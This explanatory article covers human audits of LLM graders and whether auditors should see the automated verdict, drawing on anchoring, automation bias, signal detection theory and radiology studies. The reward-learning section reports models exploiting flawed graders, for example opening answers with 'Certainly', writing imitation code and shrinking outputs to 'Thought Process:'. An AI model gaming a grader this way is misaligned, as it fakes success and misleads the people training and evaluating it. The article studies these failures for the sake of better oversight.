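# Showing or hiding the automated verdict from human auditors

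## Human audits of automated graders

A model grader is a language model that scores another AI system's output or marks it pass or fail. Developers use model graders to test and train models because people cannot read every answer. Graders make mistakes, so people check a sample of their decisions in what is called a human audit. The organisers must decide whether auditors see the grader's decision before they judge an item, afterwards, or never. Seeing the decision first may alert auditors to a flaw they would have missed, but it may also lead them to agree with a mistake.

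### What a model grader does

In Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for software teams, a grader can be code, a model or a person. Code compares an answer with a stored key or runs tests. It is fast and gives the same result every time, but it rejects valid answers that do not fit the expected pattern. A model can grade free-form answers, but it costs more than code, can give a different result on a second run, and needs calibration against human graders.

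OpenAI's *Graders*, the documentation for a product the company is retiring, shows a typical arrangement. The developer writes an instruction, a template inserts the reference answer and the answer under test, and a separate model returns a score within a set range, with some written reasoning. The developer can also set a passing threshold. The verdict is the grader's score or its pass or fail decision on one item.

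Automated graders are attractive because they cost less than human graders. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, compared five ways of setting up a grader on four collections of expert-graded responses, including essays and biology answers. The best method, which used a single rubric, matched or beat non-expert human graders in several cases, using less than a thousandth of the time and money. The non-expert grades came from a small pilot, and Dev and colleagues still urge developers to check their graders against domain experts before deployment.

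### When a mistake becomes a reward

A false pass is a flawed item that the grader accepted, and a false fail is a sound item that it rejected. In an evaluation, either error only distorts a score. In reinforcement learning, the verdict is the reward, so an error also affects how the model changes.

The model under training writes several answers to the same prompt, and the grader scores each one. The training algorithm then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. In a common method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the push on each answer is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the model writes eight flawed answers, and the grader mistakenly passes one, giving it a reward of 1 and the others 0. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the wrongly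 passed answer gets a push of about +2.6 and each of the others about −0.4. Correct verdicts would have produced no push, since all eight rewards would have been equal.

Training can tolerate a fair number of random errors like that one, but it copes much worse with errors that the model can learn to trigger. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, deliberately corrupted an exact answer checker and trained models against it on sums of decimal numbers. In one run, the checker rejected correct answers in a certain format. The model stopped using the format and took longer to reach roughly the same accuracy as with a clean checker. In another run, the checker passed anything that contained the word "Certainly". The model began opening its answers with that word, and its accuracy levelled off too low. When the trigger was "python", the model learned to write imitation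 code that output an arbitrary number, and accuracy collapsed. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, gives the accuracies as 85.6% with a clean checker, 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python". The rate of false passes at the start of training did not predict which outcome would follow.

Real graders also have weaknesses like those created by planting trigger words. Gupta and Joshi describe graders that approved a response consisting of a single colon, and a training run in which 94% of the outputs shrank to "Thought Process:". Graders vary widely in how often they err and in which direction. One language-model grader accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers on a mathematics benchmark and rejected 16.2% of the right ones. Another, tested on different material, accepted only 2.0% of the wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of the right ones.

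The rates also change during training. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used a fairly weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, to train a model on medical and science questions. At intervals, a panel of three stronger models checked the rubric criteria for which the model had just begun to earn credit. On medical questions, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of these new credits early in training and 65% by the end. On science questions, the figure rose from 63% to 75%. With a stronger grader, the medical figure stayed between 15% and 21%. The panel also consists of language models, and Mahmoud and colleagues do not treat it as ground truth. Even so, an audit done only at the start of training would have understated the problem with the weak grader.

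According to OpenAI, high scores from a grader and poor scores from human experts are a warning sign that a model has learned to exploit the grader. The comparison is informative only if the experts score independently of the grader.

### The spot audit

In a spot audit, the organiser draws a random sample of items the grader has already judged. A human auditor judges each one by the same criteria, and the organiser compares the two sets of judgements. For *SciIntBench* (2026), a test of whether models respect research integrity norms, three people labelled 1,000 responses using the same rubric as the graders. Their majority label matched GPT-5.5's verdict in 90.8% of the valid cases.

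Selecting items for human audit at random can keep estimates valid even when the automated graders are poor. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tested this in simulations with deliberately degraded graders, including one test in which all the graders were wrong together on about 8% of the items. The estimates stayed valid, and the graders' quality affected only how many human labels the method needed. But such a method estimates the human label, so if something has biased the human labels, random sampling will reproduce that bias.

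An example makes the designs easier to compare. All of its figures are invented. A batch holds 500 solutions to programming problems, and the grader has judged every one:

| | Sound | Flawed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader passes | 360 | 40 | 400 |
| Grader fails | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| Total | 365 | 135 | 500 |

So 27% of the batch is flawed, and one pass in ten is a false pass. An auditor who doesn't see the verdicts catches 80% of the flawed solutions and wrongly faults 5% of the sound ones. For simplicity, these rates are assumed to be the same for solutions the grader passed and solutions it failed. In practice, people are probably also more likely to miss a subtle bug that the grader missed.

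### Measuring the grader or getting the label right

An audit can aim to estimate the grader's error rate or to produce the best final label for each item, perhaps because the labels will be used to train a model or decide whether a piece of code ships. Whether auditors should see the grader's verdict depends on the aim.

Take measurement first. The grader passes 80% of the batch, although only 73% of it is sound. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a human-labelled sample to correct such a figure. The sample yields two rates: *a*, the share of sound items that the grader passes, and *b*, the share of flawed items that it fails. Then

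true share of sound items = (raw pass rate + *b* − 1) / (*a* + *b* − 1).

In the example, *a* is 360/365, or 0.986, and *b* is 95/135, or 0.704. The formula gives 0.504/0.690, or 0.73, which is correct. Lee and colleagues treat the human label as the truth, but the auditor in the example makes mistakes. Of the 400 solutions that passed, this auditor would fault 32 of the 40 flawed ones and 18 of the 360 sound ones. That makes 50 apparent false passes, or 12.5%, when the true figure is 10%.

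The same kind of correction works on the auditor: (0.125 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.10. It requires knowing the auditor's two error rates, and those rates must be the same whatever the grader decided. An auditor who tends to agree with a displayed verdict will miss more flaws among the passes than among the fails, so a correction that uses a single pair of rates gives the wrong answer.

Simple agreement between auditor and grader is a poor substitute for these rates. A grader that passed all 500 solutions would be right 73% of the time but never detect a flaw. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers to a multiple-choice benchmark with 84% accuracy. Yet by the paper's calculation, estimating GPT-5.5's score through that grader would take four times as many human labels as checking a random sample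 of the answers directly. Of 56 pairings of grader and model on that benchmark, only six saved any human labels.

Now suppose the aim is a correct label for every solution, and the auditor judges all 500 without seeing the verdicts. The grader gets 45 labels wrong, with 40 false passes and 5 false fails. The auditor also gets about 45 wrong, missing 27 flawed solutions and faulting about 18 sound ones. Replacing the grader's labels with the auditor's would reduce the false passes but not the total number of errors. However, the grader and the auditor mostly make their mistakes on different solutions, and only 8 of the 135 flawed solutions get past both. The verdict therefore contains information the auditor lacks, and anyone who cares only about the final label has a good reason to use it somehow.

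Medical regulators adopted a similar separation some time ago. In marketing submissions for software that marks suspicious regions on scans, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends that manufacturers measure the software's performance without a clinician involved. It adds that the clinicians who determine which abnormalities are actually present should not also be readers in the clinical study, because that would bias the results. The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) covers the other measurement, in which clinicians read scans with and without the software. This comparison tests whether the software helps its users, which it may not do even if it performs well by itself.

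Audits of model graders often mix the two aims. According to the essay *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, people often correct a grader's scores and then give the corrections back to it as examples. If the person went along with a bad score, the grader receives that mistake as a human-approved example.

### What the auditor sees, and when

In blind review, the auditor judges each item without seeing the automated verdict. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) includes a small blind audit of a grader that decided whether reported software flaws matched known vulnerabilities. Two doctoral students in security labelled 50 randomly drawn reports without seeing the grader's decisions. They agreed with each other on all 50 and with the grader on 48. In the other two, the grader had wrongly rejected a match. The researchers also checked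 every report the grader had accepted and found one false acceptance. Hiding the verdict would have achieved little in this second check, because auditors who know that every item was accepted already know the verdict. The batch of 500 mixes passes and fails to avoid this problem.

In unblinded review, the auditor sees the automated verdict before or while judging. This happens naturally when someone scrolls through a log of answers and grades, which Anthropic encourages teams to do regularly. It also happens in formal audits. *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026) adjudicated a random 20% of its graded results (272 items) by hand "against the recorded automated verdict" and confirmed 261.

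Both audits reported 96% agreement, but the figures measure different things. In the blind audit, the students independently reached the grader's answer on 48 of 50 items. In the other audit, the auditor could see the verdict and might have decided some of the 261 confirmed cases differently without it, but the total doesn't show how many. The blind audit's sample is small, so the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 87% to 99%.

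In sequential review, the auditor records a judgement, then sees the automated verdict and may revise. The FDA describes the same procedure for software that acts as a second reader. The clinician interprets the scan unaided, then immediately sees the software's marks. The FDA uses the term concurrent reading when the marks are available throughout, which corresponds to unblinded review. A sequential audit yields two labels per item, and the organiser can use the earlier one to measure the grader and the later one as the final label.

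Seeing the automated verdict may affect an auditor through anchoring or automation bias. Anchoring, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974, draws a judgement towards a value seen beforehand. An auditor who has just read "8 out of 10" may study the answer carefully and still give a score closer to 8 than they otherwise would. Automation bias means following a machine's output instead of looking for evidence and weighing it oneself. For example, an auditor who sees "pass" may not run the test that would have exposed the bug.

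Blind review guards against both, but *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* argues that it leaves people without support in a hard task. Two annotators given a long answer and a complex rubric may read the rubric differently or overlook different passages, and people tend to revise their criteria as they go. This drawback shows in the batch of 500, where the blind auditor misses 27 flawed solutions, 19 of which the grader had correctly failed.

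## How a displayed verdict shifts the auditor's judgement

Anchoring and automation bias can pull an auditor towards the grader's verdict even when it is wrong. But if the grader is usually right, its verdict is also evidence, so part of the shift is reasonable.

### Anchoring

Tversky and Kahneman, in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), asked people to estimate quantities such as the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. For each quantity, they first spun a wheel of fortune to get a number between 0 and 100. Participants said whether the true figure was higher or lower than that number, then gave their own estimate. The median estimate was 25 in a group whose wheel number was 10, and 45 in a group whose wheel number was 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

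Tversky and Kahneman explained anchoring as insufficient adjustment. People start from the given value, move towards what they believe, and stop too soon. An auditor who sees an automated score of 8 out of 10 on an answer that deserves 5 might take off a point for an unsupported claim and another for a missing step, then stop at 6 because it looks reasonable.

The starting point can also be a person's own unfinished work. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from 1 to 8. The median estimate was 2,250 when the sequence began with 8 × 7 × 6 and 512 when it began with 1 × 2 × 3. The correct answer is 40,320. Similarly, an auditor who can't see the verdict may anchor on a first impression from the opening lines of an answer, so hiding the verdict removes only one possible anchor.

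Insufficient adjustment makes most sense for scores, because "pass" isn't a number to adjust. Strack and Mussweiler's *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect* proposed a mechanism that could apply to both scores and pass/fail verdicts. When people compare a quantity with an anchor, they call up information that then comes to mind more easily when they make their own estimate. The pair's *Hypothesis-Consistent Testing and Semantic Priming in the Anchoring Paradigm* (1999) adds that people compare by testing whether the anchor might be right, which mostly brings up facts that fit it. In another of their experiments, people who had compared the average price of a car with a high figure were quicker to recognise words associated with luxury cars.

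Similarly, an auditor who sees "pass" beside a proof may ask whether the proof works, notice the valid steps, and give less thought to the invalid one. Strack, Bahnik and Mussweiler (2016), in *Anchoring*, add that the effect depends on whether the recalled information applies to the question. If so, a displayed score for style should have little influence on a judgement of correctness. Later experiments have contradicted this model, and some psychologists regard it as falsified, though anchoring itself is well established.

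### Automation bias and shortened search

Automation bias can produce two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong output, as when an auditor faults a sound solution because the grader failed it. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it. Accepting a false pass has elements of both, since the auditor follows a wrong recommendation and also misses a flaw that the grader didn't flag.

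Automated cues seem to make people less likely to look for other diagnostic information or to think hard about all the information they have, according to Linda Skitka and colleagues, who are quoted in *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in infectious disease medicine. The difficulty of checking probably matters too. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, says that people defer to an algorithm more when its output is harder to verify. If that holds for audits, a displayed verdict will influence auditors more on a long proof than on a short sum.

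Eye-tracking provides some direct evidence that people search less when they see an automated verdict. In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme examined 60 mammograms unaided, then examined them again six weeks later with commercial software that marks suspicious regions. The median reader caught 71% of the 14 cancers the software missed when working unaided, but 39% when using the software. The readers also fixed their gaze on fewer points per second with the software (0.44 instead of 0.47).

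The readers spent 6% less time looking, while the share of cancers they caught nearly halved, so they probably looked at some of the cancers and dismissed them. The sources disagree about which cases they looked at more briefly. Taib and colleagues' conference abstract reports shorter fixations on healthy cases that the software had wrongly marked. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report on the later journal article, gives the same figures for the missed cancers.

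With the software's marks on screen, the readers correctly cleared 39% of the cases it had wrongly marked, up from 21% unaided. One normal mammogram carried three marks with suspicion scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers wrongly flagged it without the software, but only two did with it. The low scores may have reassured them. Practice may also have helped, since the unaided round always came first.

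Marks do not always shorten the search. In a pilot study of chest radiographs, *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, radiologists took longer when the marks were visible. The same article describes a mammography study by Gommers and colleagues in which readers with AI support looked at less of the breast but were more accurate. A narrower search can therefore be efficient when the machine points to the right place, but it is dangerous when the machine has missed something.

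*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice from either an "AI system" or a "human expert". Their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. Showing an auditor another person's verdict might therefore cause similar problems to showing the automated grader's.

### The shift that is not a bias

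A displayed verdict would change the judgements of even an auditor with no biases, and signal detection theory can be used to calculate by how much. The theory represents everything the auditor notices about an item as a single number, the strength of the evidence that the item is flawed. For sound items, these numbers form a bell curve centred on 0. For flawed items, they form a curve of the same width centred on a higher value, *d′*. Measured in standard deviations, *d′* is the auditor's sensitivity, or ability to tell flawed items from sound ones. The auditor calls an item flawed when the evidence exceeds a chosen level, the criterion.

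In the batch of 500 solutions, the blind auditor marks 5% of the sound ones as flawed, so the criterion is 1.64 standard deviations above the centre of the sound curve. The auditor also catches 80% of the flawed ones, so the criterion is 0.84 standard deviations below the centre of the flawed curve. Adding the unrounded distances gives a *d′* of about 2.49.

The best place for the criterion depends on how common flaws are. At evidence level *x*, the flawed curve is exp(*d′x* − *d′*²/2) times as high as the sound curve. If both kinds of error cost the same, the auditor should fault an item whenever that ratio exceeds the odds that the item is sound. Taking logarithms and solving for *x* gives

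best criterion = *d′*/2 + ln(odds that the item is sound) / *d′*.

The first term is the midpoint between the two curves. In the whole batch, 365 solutions are sound and 135 are flawed, so the odds that a solution is sound are 2.7 to 1 and the best criterion lies 0.40 above the midpoint. The blind auditor already uses this criterion, and so makes the best possible use of the evidence available without the verdict.

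Now the auditor learns that the grader passed the solution. Of the passed solutions, 360 are sound and 40 are flawed, so the odds that a solution is sound rise to 9 to 1 and the best criterion moves to 0.88 above the midpoint. The ideal auditor now catches only about 64% of the flawed solutions and faults 1.7% of the sound ones. Of the failed solutions, 5 are sound and 95 are flawed, so after a "fail" the best criterion drops to 1.18 below the midpoint. The auditor then catches 99% of the flawed solutions but faults 48% of the five sound ones.

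These changes reduce the number of errors in the batch from about 45 for the blind auditor to fewer than 24 for the ideal auditor who sees the verdicts. The improvement comes mainly from the 95 flawed solutions that the grader failed, of which the blind auditor misses 19 and the ideal auditor about one. But the ideal auditor misses 14 of the 40 false passes, while the blind auditor misses only 8. Showing the verdicts therefore helps someone who wants correct labels but hurts someone who wants to count the grader's false passes.

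If an auditor who sees "pass" catches, say, 45% of the false passes, their catch rate has fallen further than the verdict justifies. The excess drop comes either from over-reliance, where the auditor sets the criterion for reporting a flaw too high, or from reduced search, which lowers sensitivity (*d′*). Looking at false alarms as well as catches helps to tell the two apart. A higher criterion reduces both, while a poorer search misses more flaws without the same reduction in false alarms.

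The 64% benchmark depends on several assumptions, including that missing a flaw is as bad as faulting a sound solution. If missing a flaw were nine times as bad, this would exactly offset the 9-to-1 odds. The criterion would return to the midpoint, and the ideal auditor would catch 89% of the false passes while faulting 11% of the sound solutions.

Another assumption is that the auditor knows how often the grader's passes are wrong. An auditor who believes that only 2% of those passes are wrong, when the true figure is 10%, will catch about 37% of the false passes. This auditor reasons correctly from a mistaken belief, and accurate information about the grader would fix the problem.

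The calculation also assumes that the auditor's evidence is unrelated to the grader's verdict within the flawed items and within the sound ones. People probably tend to miss the same subtle bugs as the grader. The false passes would then look more like sound solutions, so *d′* among the passes would be lower. The table shows what an ideal auditor achieves at different levels of sensitivity, with the flaw rates unchanged.

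| Sensitivity (*d′*) | Flawed items caught when blind | False passes caught after seeing "pass" |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 53% | 24% |
| 2.49 | 80% | 64% |
| 3.5 | 93% | 87% |

If *d′* among the passes is really 1.5, an auditor who catches 30% of the false passes is not relying on the grader too much. To know which row applies, the organiser needs blind judgements of solutions that the grader passed.

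In one study, radiologists flagged fewer women for suspected cancer when they could see an AI system's verdict. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, collected mammograms from 758 women, half of whom had cancer. Three radiologists shared the work of reading each scan twice and settling doubtful cases by discussion, first without AI and then, after six weeks, with a commercial system's positive or negative result, its score and its marks. With the AI, the share of cancers they detected fell from 81% to 75%, while the share of healthy women they correctly cleared rose from 67% to 86%.

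By the formulas above, those figures imply that *d′* rose from about 1.3 to 1.75 and that the criterion moved from 0.2 below the midpoint to 0.2 above it. The fit is rough, since each result combines several people's judgements, but it suggests that the AI supplied useful information and also made the radiologists demand more evidence before calling a scan positive. In individual readings, they changed 168 positive assessments to negative, and 111 of those changes were correct. Of the 168 changes, 161 concerned scans that the radiologist had rated 3 on a five-point scale of suspicion. A moderate shift in criterion should change borderline assessments like these and leave clear ones alone.

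However, the new criterion did not suit the sample, because the system's threshold was set for ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, while half of the women in the sample had cancer. The radiologists detected 23 fewer cancers overall, but also wrongly recalled 71 fewer healthy women.

Even without AI, they had flagged far more scans than the radiologists who originally screened the same women. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the study participants gradually noticed how common cancer was and unconsciously lowered their criterion. The original radiologists could also see biopsy histories and reported symptoms, which complicates the comparison. But rarity is known to affect detection. The Harvard professor Jeremy Wolfe says in a Diagnostic Imaging article (2025) that people miss more as the thing they are looking for becomes rarer. An auditor who receives only passes is in that position,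 because flaws are rarer among the passes than in the whole batch.

### Experiments with wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. They gave each mammogram a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious it looks. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The table shows the share of mammograms the radiologists rated correctly.

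| Radiologists | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists departed from about a fifth of the correct suggestions, so they were not copying every one. Still, they did much worse when the suggestion was wrong, even in the very experienced group. The least experienced were the most likely to follow a suggestion that overstated how suspicious a mammogram was.

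The gap between the columns overstates the harm, though. As Diagnostic Imaging noted, nobody read the mammograms without suggestions, and correct suggestions probably raised the figures in the middle column. It is hard to believe that radiologists would get only one in five right on their own, but the experiment has no unaided figure for comparison.

The study's design also gave the radiologists good reason to trust the system. After seeing ten correct suggestions in a row, someone with no prior opinion could reasonably estimate its accuracy at 92% (11/12, by Laplace's rule of succession), but its accuracy over the next 40 cases was 70%. Some of the deference was therefore a sensible response to a misleading start. An auditor who sees only correct verdicts on the first few items could make the same mistake.

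In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery. They read each scan once with commercial detection software and once without it, at least four weeks apart. In half of the scans, the software had marked at least one normal vessel as an aneurysm. The radiologists were told to look at the software's marks before the original images, which gave its errors a strong chance to influence them.

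The three inexperienced readers were certain that there was no aneurysm in 19 of their 30 judgements of places the software wrongly marked, but in only 7 when they used the software. They also recommended follow-up MRI scans 21 times with the software, compared with 9 without it. The three most experienced readers were certain in 19 of 30 judgements both with and without it. The middle group's count fell from 18 to 14 with the software, which could easily be chance.

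The software also helped the inexperienced readers. They found 69% of the aneurysms unaided and all of them with the marks, while the share of patients they correctly cleared fell from 81% to 66%. This drop was not statistically significant in such a small sample. All three groups read faster with the software, by 24% on average, and the experienced readers showed no clear loss of accuracy. So an auditor who reads faster isn't necessarily careless.

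Two of the radiologists said they would feel obliged to follow up a finding marked by the software, even one they doubted, because of the possible legal consequences. In signal detection terms, the mark changed the consequences of an error without changing what they believed. Something similar could happen in an audit if auditors have to justify disagreeing with the grader but not agreeing with it.

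*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) is the closest medical parallel to reading a language model's verdict on a text. Twenty trainee radiologists read written descriptions of 15 fictional breast-imaging cases, which ChatGPT-4 Turbo had generated and two specialists had checked. Each description came with an "AI estimated malignancy risk" and a short interpretation. Every case had one version with a suitable estimate and another with an estimate that was wrong by at least 33 percentage points, and each trainee saw only one of the two.

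When the AI's estimates were wrong, the ten early-stage trainees chose the right next step for the patient in 45% of cases, compared with 77% when the estimates were right. Their accuracy on malignant cases fell from 92% to 48%. The ten advanced trainees' overall accuracy barely changed (91% and 89%). They also distrusted the AI when it was wrong. On a five-point scale, their median confidence in it was 5 when it was right and 1 when it was wrong, compared with 4 and 3 for the early-stage trainees.

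All three experiments found that inexperienced people were more affected, but this doesn't show that they were more biased, because people with weaker evidence of their own should defer more. An ideal auditor with a *d′* of 1.5 goes from catching 53% of flawed items to catching 24% of false passes, while one with a *d′* of 3.5 loses only a few points. Some of the early-stage trainees' evidence was weak, since even with suitable estimates they put only 44% of the malignant cases in the right BI-RADS group.

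Experience does not guarantee protection against a wrong verdict either. The readers in Taib and colleagues' eye-tracking study had a median of 14 years' experience, but they still missed far more cancers when the software had missed them too. For audits, the relevant measure of experience is probably how well the auditor can judge the particular material. A senior programmer may have a high *d′* on code and a low one on a proof in algebraic geometry.

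### Simulated systems and planted errors

Experimenters plant errors or choose cases with many errors because naturally occurring ones may be too rare to study with a few readers. Sánchez objects that the AI's error rate in the study by Dratsch and colleagues, 12 in 40, is far higher than that of systems used in clinics. The AI was also simulated, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. In his view, the study shows that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice but not how large the effect would be in routine screening.

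Planting many errors in a tool's advice can exaggerate the tool's overall harm, because most of its advice would be right in practice. It may also make reasonable habits look like poor judgement. In the eye-tracking study, 14 of the 20 cases that the software treated as clear were cancers. In real screening, nearly all such cases would be healthy, so a reader who relied on that experience would do badly in the test.

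But a realistic error rate could make each error harder to catch. If only 1% of the grader's passes were flawed, the ideal auditor with a *d′* of 2.49 would catch 27% of them. People may also trust a reliable system more than one they have often seen fail. Simply scaling down the planted rates therefore cannot predict what would happen with a better system.

Error rates like these are plausible for model graders, as Mahmoud and colleagues found when they trained a model against a weak grader. A more serious limitation of this evidence is that none of the radiologists was checking code, proofs or long answers against a rubric.

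Some of the findings come from simulated systems, but the studies by Al-Bazzaz, Kim and Taib and their colleagues all used commercial software, although on selected cases. *Black Box Warning* also describes a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of the cases, and in 10% it led to unnecessary drugs.

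### Warnings and training

If people defer to a machine because they overestimate it, telling them about its mistakes should reduce that deference. Vicente and Matute (2026) tested this in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, using three experiments with an invented medical task. Participants judged whether each image contained more dark or light cells, which determined whether the patient had a fictional disease. A simulated AI's answer appeared beside each image. The AI was wrong on 10 of the 60 images, and those 10 all had the same 60-to-40 split of colours.

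In the first experiment, participants who read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong made errors on 13% of the images where the AI was wrong. The error rate on those images was 20% for participants who read that 80% of the recommendations were correct, and 29% for those who read nothing about the AI's accuracy. Only the difference between the first and last groups was statistically clear, and only in the second half of the assisted trials. In the second experiment, a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes also reduced errors.

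The third experiment repeated the general warning and added a group that worked without the AI. The warning's benefit almost disappeared while the AI was on. Warned participants made errors on 32% of the images the AI got wrong, and unwarned participants on 35%. The unaided group made errors on only 4%. After the experimenters switched the AI off, the warned group's error rate fell to 15% and the unwarned group's to 24%. The warning seems to have done more to stop people from repeating the AI's mistake in their own later judgements than to stop them from following it at the time.

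Judging by the unaided group's results, participants deferred to the AI too much. The unaided group's error rates on the two kinds of closely balanced image correspond to a *d′* of about 2.9. The AI gave one of its two answers 40 times, including all ten of its mistakes, so that answer was right three times out of four. By the formula above, an ideal participant with that information would have made errors on roughly 15% of the images where the AI was wrong. The actual error rates were more than twice as high. Even 15% is a generous allowance, because the AI gave the same answer on all closely balanced images, so its advice there didn't help participants tell which colour was more common.

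This is the clearest case of over-reliance among these experiments, although the participants were lay people doing a short online task for about £1.30. It also suggests that knowing the AI's error rate isn't enough to prevent over-reliance. In the third experiment, both assisted groups followed the AI too often, even though more than 80% of participants in both reported noticing mistakes and their average estimate of its error rate, about 20%, was close to the true 17%.

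Longer training has not reliably solved the problem either. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Half could consult a language model's unaltered suggestions on six written cases, and the other half received suggestions with serious errors planted in three of the cases. The physicians who received the errors reasoned less accurately. Because everyone had taken the course, the trial could not show whether untrained physicians would have done worse. Dratsch suggested to RSNA, the Radiological Society of North America, that another approach is to make people feel accountable for their own decisions. An audit could do that by scoring auditors on items whose correct label is known, including some that the grader got wrong.

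## How a displayed verdict distorts the measured error rate

An audit counts how often the auditor disagrees with the grader. If seeing the verdict makes the auditor more likely to agree with it, the audit counts fewer disagreements, and the grader looks more accurate than it is.

### Scoring a model against people who saw its answers

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, recruited 410 online workers to label excerpts from recorded community conversations. Most of the work concerned 200 quotes from New Yorkers about COVID-19 and vaccination. Workers ticked whichever of 20 labels applied to each quote, such as "Employers" or "Mistrust or Skepticism". Five people labelled each quote, and a label entered the answer key if at least three of them chose it.

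A control group worked unaided, while three other groups saw the labels that GPT-4 had chosen. The first saw them in a "Suggested tags" line below the quote, the second saw the same line with a note that the tags came from AI, and the third saw them already highlighted in the answer form. Schroeder and colleagues then calculated the share of GPT-4's labels that the workers had also chosen, and repeated the calculation with stricter thresholds for the answer key.

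| Workers who had to choose a label | Overlap with GPT-4, unaided | Overlap with GPT-4, suggestions shown |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

Part of the jump probably comes from the majority vote. Suppose each worker independently has a 45% chance of choosing a given GPT-4 label. At least three out of five will then choose it 41% of the time. If the suggestion raises each worker's chance to 70%, a majority will choose it 84% of the time. These probabilities are only illustrative, since some labels are more obvious than others. But adding more auditors may not remove anchoring, because a majority vote tends to cancel independent errors but can amplify a bias that all the auditors share.

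The effect on GPT-4's measured performance was large. Schroeder and colleagues used the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the model's labels that people also applied, and recall is the share of the people's labels that the model also applied. Then

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which is high only if both are high. Against the unaided workers' answer key, GPT-4's average F1 across the 20 labels was 0.47. Against the key from workers who had seen its suggestions as text, it was 0.79. GPT-4's own labels were the same in both comparisons. Llama 3.1, an open model that supplied the suggestions in a repeat of the experiment, went from 0.44 to 0.79.

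The gain varied by label. For "Health Education & Support", GPT-4's score rose from 0.20 to 0.76, but for discussion of a post-pandemic future it stayed at 0.81, perhaps because the workers already agreed with GPT-4 there. The suggestions also changed the apparent findings about New Yorkers. Unaided workers found 4 quotes in which someone based a vaccine decision on data, while workers who saw the suggestions found 19.

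Workers spent an average of 54 seconds on a quote without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's, although the assisted groups also answered an extra question about the suggestions' quality. The assisted workers reported more confidence in their answers and did not fail the attention checks significantly more often. An organiser monitoring only time, confidence and attention would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

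A displayed verdict can affect experts too. In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) asked four specialists in international policy to assign topics from a list of 20 to paragraphs of interviews about AI policy in India. Each specialist worked on one transcript unaided and on a different one with GPT-4's topics displayed. With the topics displayed, the specialists' average agreement with GPT-4 rose from 0.439 to 0.715, measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for complete agreement. GPT-4's measured precision rose from 44% to 71% and its recall from 58% to 80%.

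One specialist's agreement with GPT-4 rose from 0.29 to 0.84, while another's barely changed, from 0.60 to 0.62. Some of this variation may come from the transcripts, since nobody labelled the same one twice. Unlike Schroeder's workers, the specialists sped up considerably, from an average of 96 words a minute to 225. But that average covers only three people, because interruptions spoiled the fourth specialist's timings, and one of the three went from 87 words a minute to 330. This was the specialist whose agreement barely changed, so a fast auditor isn't necessarily copying the verdict.

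In an earlier stage of the experiment, two of the specialists drew up a topic list while looking at 22 topics suggested by GPT-4. They mostly grouped or removed suggestions instead of adding their own, and ended with 12 topics, while the two who worked unaided ended with 27. The final list that all four agreed on had 20 topics, including five that GPT-4 had missed, such as policing and surveillance. An auditor who checks a grader's list of flaws could similarly remove items without looking for flaws the grader missed.

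Both experiments used models that are now old, and Schroeder's workers were not specialists. More importantly, neither task had clear right answers. People choosing among 20 overlapping labels will overlook some that apply, and a suggestion can remind them. Some of the rise in GPT-4's scores could therefore come from a better answer key. Llama's labels matched GPT-4's better (an average F1 of 0.62) than either model's matched the unaided workers'. The models may share a mistaken reading of the labels, or the workers may have been inconsistent.

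### When there is a right answer

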